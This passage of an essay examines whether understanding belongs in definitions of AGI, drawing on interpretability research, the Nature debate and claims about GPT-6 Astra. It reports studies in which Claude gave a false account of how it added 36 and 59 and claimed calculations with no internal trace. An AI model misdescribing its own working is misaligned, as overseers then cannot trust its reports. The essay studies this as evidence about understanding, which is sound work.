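1. Write a few thousand questions about different bags, and note how many red balls are left in each.
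2. Run the model on every question and record the numbers in one layer.
3. Use most of the questions to fit a formula that predicts the count of red balls from those numbers.
4. Try the formula on the remaining questions.

If the formula predicts well, the count is present in that layer in some form, but the model may not be using it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that researchers can often read several descriptions of a situation from the same numbers, and they can't tell from a probe which one the model relies on. The result also depends on which description they try. In networks that play the board game Othello, probes gave different results for the standard description of the board and for one inverted according to whose turn it was.

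An intervention tests whether a model uses a representation to produce its answer. Suppose a model is asked for the probability of drawing two red balls in a row, without replacement, from a bag of five balls, three of them red. It should answer 3/5 × 2/4, or 3/10, because two of the four balls left after the first draw are red. If researchers change its internal state to represent one remaining red ball instead of two, a model that uses the count should answer 3/5 × 1/4, or 3/20. Ablation is a cruder intervention that removes part of the network's activity to see whether performance suffers.

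*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature, or pattern of internal activity that stands for one thing, that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when the bridge came up in different languages, under different descriptions or in pictures, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but such an extreme intervention is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

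### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer. Its task was the one Freeborn later used, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data, long after it had learned the training pairs. Freeborn's experiment showed the same delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking.

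Nanda and colleagues then worked out that the network was adding numbers as if they were positions on a clock face with 113 hours, each about 3.19 degrees from the next. The number 110 is at 350.44 degrees and 5 is at 15.93 degrees. Adding the angles gives 366.37 degrees, which is a full turn plus 6.37 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer because 115 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 2. The network never has to divide, since a total above 112 goes round the circle again. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the basic idea as representing numbers as rotations and combining the rotations.

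The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it can't add two angles directly. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the angles of the two numbers:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

To turn the result back into a number, it then computes cos(x + y − z) for each possible answer, where z is that answer's angle. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is right.

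On a single circle, the right answer, 2, is hard to distinguish from its neighbour 3, because 2 scores 1 and 3 scores 0.998. The network separates them by adding the scores from five circles, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on one circle, but only the right answer scores exactly 1 on all five. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbour about −2.

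Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation with ablations. Removing the parts of the network's output that corresponded to any one of the five circles made performance much worse, and removing all five reduced it to chance. Removing everything else improved performance slightly. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy.

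This is good evidence of more than memorisation, because the circles reproduce the structure of the problem and work for every pair, including unseen pairs that a table of the training pairs would not contain. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 passes. The circular method then developed until about pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance suddenly improved only when the network began to shed its memorised answers, so an ordinary test would have missed the general method as it developed. However, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth only because they had already worked out the finished method.

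It would be too generous to say that this network understands arithmetic, because it has a compact model of only one problem and can't explain a sum or use a different divisor. Networks trained on this problem also don't all use the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found an alternative they called "pizza" and showed that a network can use several methods in parallel. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

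### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied similar ideas to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the model's individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for part of it, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. This describes the substitute rather than Claude itself, so they checked the most important steps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

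"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One path estimates the total at about 92. The other looks only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and uses a stored fact to conclude that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95.

The model also uses the stored fact about 6 and 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. The same feature became active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 36 + 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

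Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the computation in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

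Claude correctly explained why 36 + 59 is 95 but gave a false account of how it had worked this out. Hills' list of abilities includes explaining why something is so and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases, but not describing one's own method, so by her criteria the mismatch alone doesn't count against Claude. It does make a good explanation weaker evidence of the other abilities on the list. A teacher expects a pupil who explains carrying correctly to get other sums right, because the pupil presumably uses the method she has described. The teacher can't assume this about Claude. Testers should therefore score explanations separately and not treat them as reports of the model's method.

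People can also give false accounts of their methods. Someone might work out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 and subtracting 1, then describe the method taught in school when asked. The example is also only one short exchange with a small model that answered without writing out its working. But written working doesn't fully solve the problem. When Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, its working sometimes included a claim to have done a calculation that Anthropic's researchers could find no trace of inside the model.

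A medical example was more encouraging. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The patient's symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention, and those features then activated others for its remaining symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the other diagnosis it had represented.

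This is the kind of evidence the doctor wanted when deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. But Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a simple, textbook case. In another, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the possible diagnoses. They warn that such results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### Good predictions without the law of gravitation

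Vafa and colleagues doubt that inspecting a model's internal states reliably predicts what it will do on new data, so they study how it learns instead. They reason that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should need only a few examples to learn another quantity that follows from the same mechanics.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

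Then they trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law says that

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance played no part. A simple comparison method that received the true masses and distances led to Newton's law every time.

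One reason for caution is that a model can predict orbits very well without using forces, as Kepler did before Newton. Another is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit in these simulations, so the model couldn't have learned the mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training, which left only the distance to vary. The model also failed when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. But the comparison method received the relevant quantities directly, while the transformer had to extract them from positions. The experiment is strong evidence that the model didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence that nothing inside the model corresponded to the quantities in the law.

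A smaller test covered three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems with 450 observations, the models received 10 force values and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but the models weren't told that the values were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and not realise that it applied.

A further experiment with Othello suggests that such models instead learn enough about the position to predict the next move, which is all their original training rewarded. The networks chose legal moves about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the whole board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

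### Three kinds of internal evidence

Beckmann and Queloz agree that successful prediction doesn't establish what a model has learned, but they are more optimistic that examining its internals can. They see understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds, each with its own evidence inside the model.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | What to look for inside | Example |
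|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things, in a fact | Links between features | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts, under a rule | A compact circuit that carries out the rule | Modular addition |

Distinguishing kinds of understanding is more informative than asking whether a model understands, and it shows how much the answer depends on the standard. Researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a definition of AGI that required only conceptual understanding would exclude few language models. Principled understanding is more demanding, and the orbit model seems to lack it.

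Much of the clearest evidence for principled understanding comes from arithmetic. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report a finding by Feucht and colleagues from the same year. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and later converts this to February. It also represents numbers on several circles at once. A circle that repeats every 5 can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but one that repeats every 20 can. A method much like the tiny network's therefore also appears in a model that nobody trained specifically for arithmetic.

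### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann describe language models as "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and may combine, compete or replace one another. So they think that researchers who find one good mechanism would usually be wrong to treat it as the place where the model's understanding is.

One of their examples is a study of GPT-2, an early language model, by Chen and colleagues (2026). The researchers searched for a small part of the network that could do a task on its own, then repeated the search while discouraging the use of connections they had already found. Across twenty searches, they found several parts that could each do the task and barely overlapped. This complicates ablation, in which researchers suppress a mechanism and check whether performance changes. If performance stays the same, the mechanism may still have been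 producing the answer before a backup took over.

A less reliable mechanism can also override a more reliable one. Queloz and Beckmann cite research on a circuit that correctly detects whether an argument is logically valid. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the argument's statements are plausible, can override this circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. In research on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the original failures didn't show that the model lacked the ability.

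The opposite error is to assume that success has a sound basis. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to reliably tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They examined the model's internals and found that it was using the names of actors who happened to appear in good or bad reviews, and replacing a name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann also use this idea to dispute an earlier result. Keyon Vafa and others had trained a network to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. In forthcoming work, Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas say they recovered an accurate map from the network's internal states. They trace the errors to the network's weak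 record of where the taxi is, which lets noise activate the wrong junction on difficult routes. If they are right, the network had learned the map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Other researchers will need to check this, particularly since an accurate map in the internal states is partly the kind of evidence that Vafa and colleagues distrust.

Under the definition Queloz and Beckmann draw from such cases, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates sound mechanisms that control what the model says or does. The mechanisms don't have to be the same every time, and a mechanism may combine rough methods, as in Claude's addition. They use "depth" for how accurate and general the mechanisms behind a model's understanding are, and "hold" for how reliably those mechanisms are activated and determine the output.

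The invented program that got six of the ten altered probability questions right might contain a general rule for drawing balls from a bag, which a remembered fraction overrode in the other four. In that case, its understanding would be deep but have a weak hold. Or it might have only a few narrow rules of thumb that always work on six types of question and don't cover the other four, so that its understanding would be shallow but have a firm hold. The score is the same either way, but a program that already has the general rule may need only a little more training to use it consistently. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 study of this sort by Venhoff and colleagues. By prompting a basic model's internal states to plan, check or backtrack at the right moments, the researchers closed most of the gap between it and a model with full training in reasoning.

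### Whether inspection can supply a criterion for AGI

"Levels of AGI" allowed in its footnote that interpretability might one day make processes measurable. One obstacle is that people can trace only a little of what happens inside a large model. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic said that understanding what the method showed took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, and about 750 of them might not give satisfying insight.

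Those figures date from March 2025, and the tools may have improved since. But in September 2026 Queloz and Beckmann still relied mainly on evidence from relatively small models, and accepted that the largest ones are difficult to reverse-engineer. The prompts that researchers can trace aren't a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a model's answers come from sound mechanisms.

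Queloz and Beckmann reply that a full reconstruction is often unnecessary, because investigating how a model does one type of task may be enough. That could help a hospital that uses a model for one purpose. This approach helps much less with AGI, which covers most cognitive tasks, especially since they say evidence about one capacity, such as explaining a procedure, may not apply to another, such as carrying it out.

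Somebody also has to decide which mechanisms are sound. Their definition requires that the parts of a sound mechanism correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and that the mechanism would give correct answers reliably enough if it controlled the output. People agree about what is correct in arithmetic, but even there inspecting the mechanism isn't enough. Suppose Claude picks the number nearest its estimate that has the right last digit. If the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. Researchers have to test many sums to find out how often the estimate is that far off, so a judgment that the mechanism is sound rests partly on behaviour.

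In other subjects, experts disagree about the structure that a sound mechanism should reflect. Two historians with different explanations of the First World War could study the same links between a model's features and reach opposite verdicts on whether it understands the war. Access is also a problem. Vafa and colleagues couldn't train the commercial models further because the developers keep those models private. Queloz and Beckmann point out that companies increasingly publish internal evidence in the reports that accompany new models, but a company that wants to announce AGI has a conflict of interest when it inspects its own model.

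Depth and hold come in degrees, but neither has a unit, and Queloz and Beckmann's definition sets no minimum for either. A regulator could choose a cut-off, for example by requiring that changing a sound mechanism change the answer as predicted in 95 of 100 sampled cases. But a good system could fail this test if backup mechanisms kept its answer the same, and nobody knows what score a person would get.

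No one can trace a person's addition neuron by neuron, let alone swap the representation of a 6 for a 9. Queloz and Beckmann, like Freeborn, accept that human understanding is also a patchwork, and they add that different pathways in the brain can do the same job. They think people coordinate the pieces better than machines do, often with help from pen and paper or other people, so someone who can explain a task can usually do it too. That difference is a good reason to inspect machines more closely before trusting them, but it doesn't justify saying that a machine falls short of human understanding because some of its mechanisms are crude. An equally close inspection of a person might find crude mechanisms too.

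Inspecting a model's internal states can still improve behavioural tests for people and machines. Once researchers know that a model judges film reviews by the actors' names, anyone can swap the names and see whether its verdict changes, without access to those states. They can also give people the same altered reviews.

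## Applying the criterion to claims that AGI has arrived

Altered questions and inspection of a model's internal states can both provide evidence about understanding, but a definition of AGI still has to say what to do with that evidence. It could use understanding in any of four ways:

- As a requirement. A system has to be competent enough and also has to understand.
- As a component. Understanding earns points towards a total.
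- As evidence. AGI means competence alone, but tests of understanding help to show whether a system's competence will carry over to new cases.
- Not at all. Only performance on tasks counts.

### Four rules for one exam

The invented student and program both scored 90% on the probability exam, but on the altered questions the student scored 90% and the program 60%. If understanding is a requirement and the pass mark is 80% on both tests, the student passes and the program fails. If understanding is a component with half the weight, the student averages 90% and the program 75%, so both pass if the pass mark is 70%. An examiner who uses the altered questions as evidence would call the program competent on familiar questions but expect it to get only about 60% of unfamiliar ones right. If understanding doesn't count, the two are tied and both pass.

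A requirement needs its own pass mark, fixed before anyone sees the results. A natural choice is the score that people who can define a concept get on the same altered questions. If understanding means being able to explain and infer, independent testers can judge whether a system has it. If it means having a compact model, they will also want help from researchers with access to the system's internal states. If it means conscious grasp, nobody can yet judge whether a system has it.

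To be a component of an AGI score, understanding needs a scale and a weight. Suppose someone added it to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains as an equal eleventh. A system with full marks in the other ten and none for understanding would score 10/11, or 91%. Their definition requires 100%, so understanding would be necessary. With any pass mark up to 90%, a system could count as AGI without understanding anything. The people who choose the weight and pass mark therefore influence the verdict at least as much as the people who run the tests.

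To use understanding as evidence, testers need to set a limit on how far a system's score may differ from the score they predicted. They could predict from a system's published results that it will get 90% of new cases in some field right, and then test it on 250 of them. Chance would rarely move the result by more than about four percentage points, so a score of 70% would show that the competence hadn't carried over to the new cases. Someone with no stake in the result should hold the new cases and judge the system. Inspecting the system could help the judge choose difficult cases, but a strange internal mechanism wouldn't disqualify a system that kept succeeding.

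A definition of AGI that leaves out understanding needs only a list of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with, and a standard of reliability. Anyone who can run the tests can judge whether a system qualifies. This is the easiest definition to apply, although its supporters still disagree about which tasks and which people to use.

### The argument in *Nature*

In their February comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue that a system's behaviour can show that it understands. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that when we judge other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer it from conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

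Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading language models already reach the first two tiers. They don't require the last tier, because very few people reach it either. For the first tier, Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. This rate is far higher than Turing had predicted.

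The comment sets no exact threshold, on the grounds that any would be arbitrary. It relies on the clear cases of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. That is reasonable for explaining a concept, but a contract or regulation needs a way to classify the systems in between.

Chen and colleagues also reply to the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson notes that critics who say this expect the models to fail on truly new problems. That makes the objection testable, and the olympiad results count against it because the organisers write new problems each year, though how new these are is debatable. On Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, several philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether models can go beyond their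 training data or only fill gaps within it. One observed that this distinction is hard to apply when nobody can say what a training set as large as much of the internet covers.

Another objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". Testers can check for this ability by asking how the odds change if the first ball goes back in the bag. But a patchwork of local rules could also answer many such questions, so the ability to predict is a weaker condition than having a compact model. Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, complained that the reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese room and doesn't address it. He is right about the conflict, since the man in the room could answer what-if questions about hamburgers without understanding them.

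Chen and colleagues also don't count slow learning against a system. They say that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. But the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. These two definitions, both based on what a system can do, therefore disagree even without a criterion of understanding.

### Maudlin and the fake fruit

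The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that a lookup table refutes the definition in the comment, and that judging people and machines differently isn't a bias. When you buy fruit, he says, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have spent a lot of time making imitation apples. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from a person without a phone is relevant to whether it shows intelligence.

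A small calculation shows why he is right about this. Suppose an examiner starts with a 50% chance that a candidate understands probability. Candidates who understand it pass the exam 90% of the time. A person who doesn't understand it passes 10% of the time, but a language model that doesn't understand it passes 80% of the time, because it has read so many similar exams. After a pass, the chances that each candidate understands are:

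Person: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Model: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The same exam result is strong evidence about whether the person understands, but almost none about whether the model does. The examiner can then set altered questions that a model without understanding would pass only 10% of the time, regardless of its exam result. If models that understand still pass 90% of the time and this one passes, the chance that it understands rises to 91%.

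Chen and colleagues can therefore accept Maudlin's point about background knowledge and respond with better tests. They would have to show that the tests rule out the particular shortcuts available to a machine, which is more than people normally ask of each other. Better tests wouldn't answer his point about the definition, because a complete lookup table would also answer the altered questions correctly. To address that point, they would need to exclude systems that rely mainly on stored answers, which would also meet Block's objection. Maudlin still wouldn't be satisfied, since he told another commenter that no output alone could convince him.

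### Built systems and imitation

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not two comparable black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from people, and nobody fully understands how their minds work. Engineers built language models, and Vannacci argues that their known mechanism, statistically optimising the prediction of text, is enough to explain what they do. Vannacci would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

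This is the easiest reply for Chen and colleagues to answer. Training rewards predicting text, but that doesn't explain how a particular model gets a particular answer. Researchers had to trace Claude's internal features to discover how it adds two numbers. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's condition is also impossible to meet, because everything a computer program does has a full mechanistic explanation. If neuroscientists ever completed a similar explanation of the brain, it wouldn't show that people had never been intelligent.

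Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to judge a system by the same tests it was built to pass. Companies design language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so such text is poor evidence of thought. He would rather say that a model behaves as if it knows the law than that it knows the law.

New tests that played no part in a model's development would answer the charge of circularity. Salvaggio also raises a problem that further testing doesn't resolve. He accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can, since the code either runs or doesn't. Comforting a lonely person is different, because the person may want somebody's company rather than a suitable sentence. A system could have every competence on a list and still be unable to provide that company.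 This doesn't refute a definition based on competence, but it is a good reason not to give a machine a job just because it is called "AGI".

Feser makes the most fundamental objection. He says the definition in the comment is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence, and he thinks it is too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. He compares language models to stage magicians, whose methods produce only illusions, so the audience knows that even a very good show isn't real magic. Like Searle, he thinks computers respond only to the form of symbols, so better results only make the simulation more convincing.

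Chen and colleagues can avoid the circularity by listing the tasks. The comparison with gold helps Feser less than it seems to, because a jeweller can tell gold from pyrite by weighing or scratching it, and Feser offers no comparable test for intelligence. He describes intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. He would call a machine's success at these a simulation too, even though they sound testable. A commenter on his blog asked whether there was any specific behaviour he thought computers would never manage. In the calculation above, Feser starts with a 0% chance that the model understands, so no test result can raise it. To persuade him, Chen and colleagues would have to refute his argument about symbols.

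Some other criticisms don't depend on understanding. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to require a body. They could easily fix this by excluding physical skills from the list of tasks.

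### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Both have a commercial interest in the claim. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang's post promoted the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to develop Astra and the 400,000 he wants to bring online. He had announced AGI before, and had recently suggested that the term was effectively meaningless. The claim could still be true, but nobody can check it without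 a definition.

The AGI Society, which has links to a research conference and a journal on the subject, tried to check the claim that Astra is AGI by comparing the model with tests that researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. OpenAI reports uneven results for Astra, with 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

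It also gives Astra no credit for work done by other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. Outside mathematicians still had to examine it. Even if the proof is correct, most of the credit belongs to the internal model, which nobody had called AGI.

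Gary Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to ten tasks he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This definition is also based on competence, but it has the advantage that its threshold was set before Astra existed. Like Chen and colleagues' standard, it uses behaviour as evidence, although Marcus's tasks are much harder.

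Three specialists Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree just as widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. New test results probably wouldn't get the three to agree, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about range, Bach about learning and Goertzel about originality.

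### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores add

The best evidence of how Astra handles new situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal, the rules and a plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores on its semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores are for the same model, but with different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

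The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

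Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, a very large improvement over the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize had scored an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, at 0.43%. Many news reports, including one by TNW, overstated the improvement by comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

Which score belongs to Astra depends on what "Astra" refers to. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had held Sol back. Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at a long game, but few people would conclude that she couldn't understand it. However, a harness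 that suits one company's models makes them harder to compare with other companies' models. Someone describing the product that customers use can reasonably cite the higher score, but claims that Astra is better than other companies' models should rely on the standard harness.

Two findings bear more directly on understanding. On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, so it wasn't just trying everything until something worked. ARC Prize also found that Astra built compact models of unfamiliar environments, writing a game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had developed itself. This is close to understanding, if understanding means having a compact model.

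The finding comes from what Astra wrote, and a model can describe its own method wrongly, as Claude did when it explained how it adds. Testers could check whether Astra's rules affect what it does by editing them. Suppose its notes include the rule that red doors open after two steps. If testers change "two" to "three" before Astra's next move, it should wait one step longer if it uses the rule. This would be a version of the experiments in which researchers change a network's internal state, but it wouldn't require access to the network.

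According to AGI Society, ARC Prize cautions that a system can reach the top of ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the organization had tested and said it marked a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The two statements are compatible. Games with hidden rules are a good test of learning by exploration, but they don't involve tasks such as diagnosing a patient, and some of the skills may not transfer. Developers can also practise on the public games, which makes the format more familiar even if the hidden games are new.

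Competence at one legal task may not carry over to another. The law professor Brian Leiter argued on Leiter Reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written opinions, which give legal reasons, but judges are sometimes also influenced by policy or politics and don't write that down. If he is right, a high score on a law exam would be a poor guide to how well a model predicts the outcome of an appeal. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and someone else thought further training could fix it. Testers can check whether the competence carries over without settling this disagreement, by asking the model to predict a few hundred new judgments and counting how many it gets right.

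### Four verdicts on Astra

The table applies the four rules to the evidence available in September 2026. It splits the requirement in two because the verdict depends on what "understanding" means.

| Role of understanding | Is Astra AGI? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (explaining and inferring, or a compact model) | Not established | Altered questions in many fields, people's results on the same questions, studies of Astra's internal states |
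| Requirement (conscious grasp) | No verdict possible | Any agreed test |
| Component of a total | No total to report | A scale and a weight for understanding, scores for Astra in the other domains |
| Evidence that competence carries over | Supported for unfamiliar games, open for most other tasks | Predictions checked on new cases in other fields |
| None | Yes by Chen and colleagues' standard, open by stricter ones | Tests on most cognitive tasks, evidence about paid work |

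The "yes" in the last row assumes that Astra is at least as capable as the models Chen and colleagues had in mind in February. Searle and Feser would change the verdict on conscious grasp to a plain "no" on philosophical grounds, without a test.

People who accept the same test results and leave understanding out of their criteria can still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because some require expert performance in several fields and others require success at most cognitive tasks. Requiring understanding in a testable sense would set a stricter standard, but much of the missing evidence is the same either way. Testers need new questions in many more fields, with results from people for comparison. Testing whether Astra's competence carries over to medicine or law would also provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether it understands those fields.

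### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large commercial agreement depended on the meaning of "AGI". Aguilera Briones traces its history through public statements and reports, since the contract itself is private:

- Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI apparently had the power to decide when it had reached AGI.
- In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its exclusive arrangement for offering access to the models through its cloud service, would last until AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.
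- In April 2026, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

OpenAI's published definition of AGI, in its charter, is based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. Neither definition mentions understanding. A system could also meet one definition and not the other, since a company might earn $100 billion from a system that does only a few kinds of work well. The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", which could exclude a system that Chen and colleagues would accept as AGI. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions without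 setting goals of its own.

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI early in 2026, while the October terms applied. A panel that required only expert answers in several fields might have agreed, and Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights. If the panel had required evidence about most paid work, or tests of understanding in every field, Microsoft would probably have kept those rights for longer. The two companies would have had opposite interests in the choice of definition, which is a good reason for having an independent panel. But even an independent panel would have needed a written definition, with a threshold, before it could judge the declaration.

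By the time Brockman made his remark in September, the same declaration would have mattered much less commercially. Aguilera Briones says that the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has any role, so there isn't enough evidence to say that they abandoned the trigger because nobody could apply it. They did, however, change the arrangements for deciding the question twice within seven years.

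### A contested term

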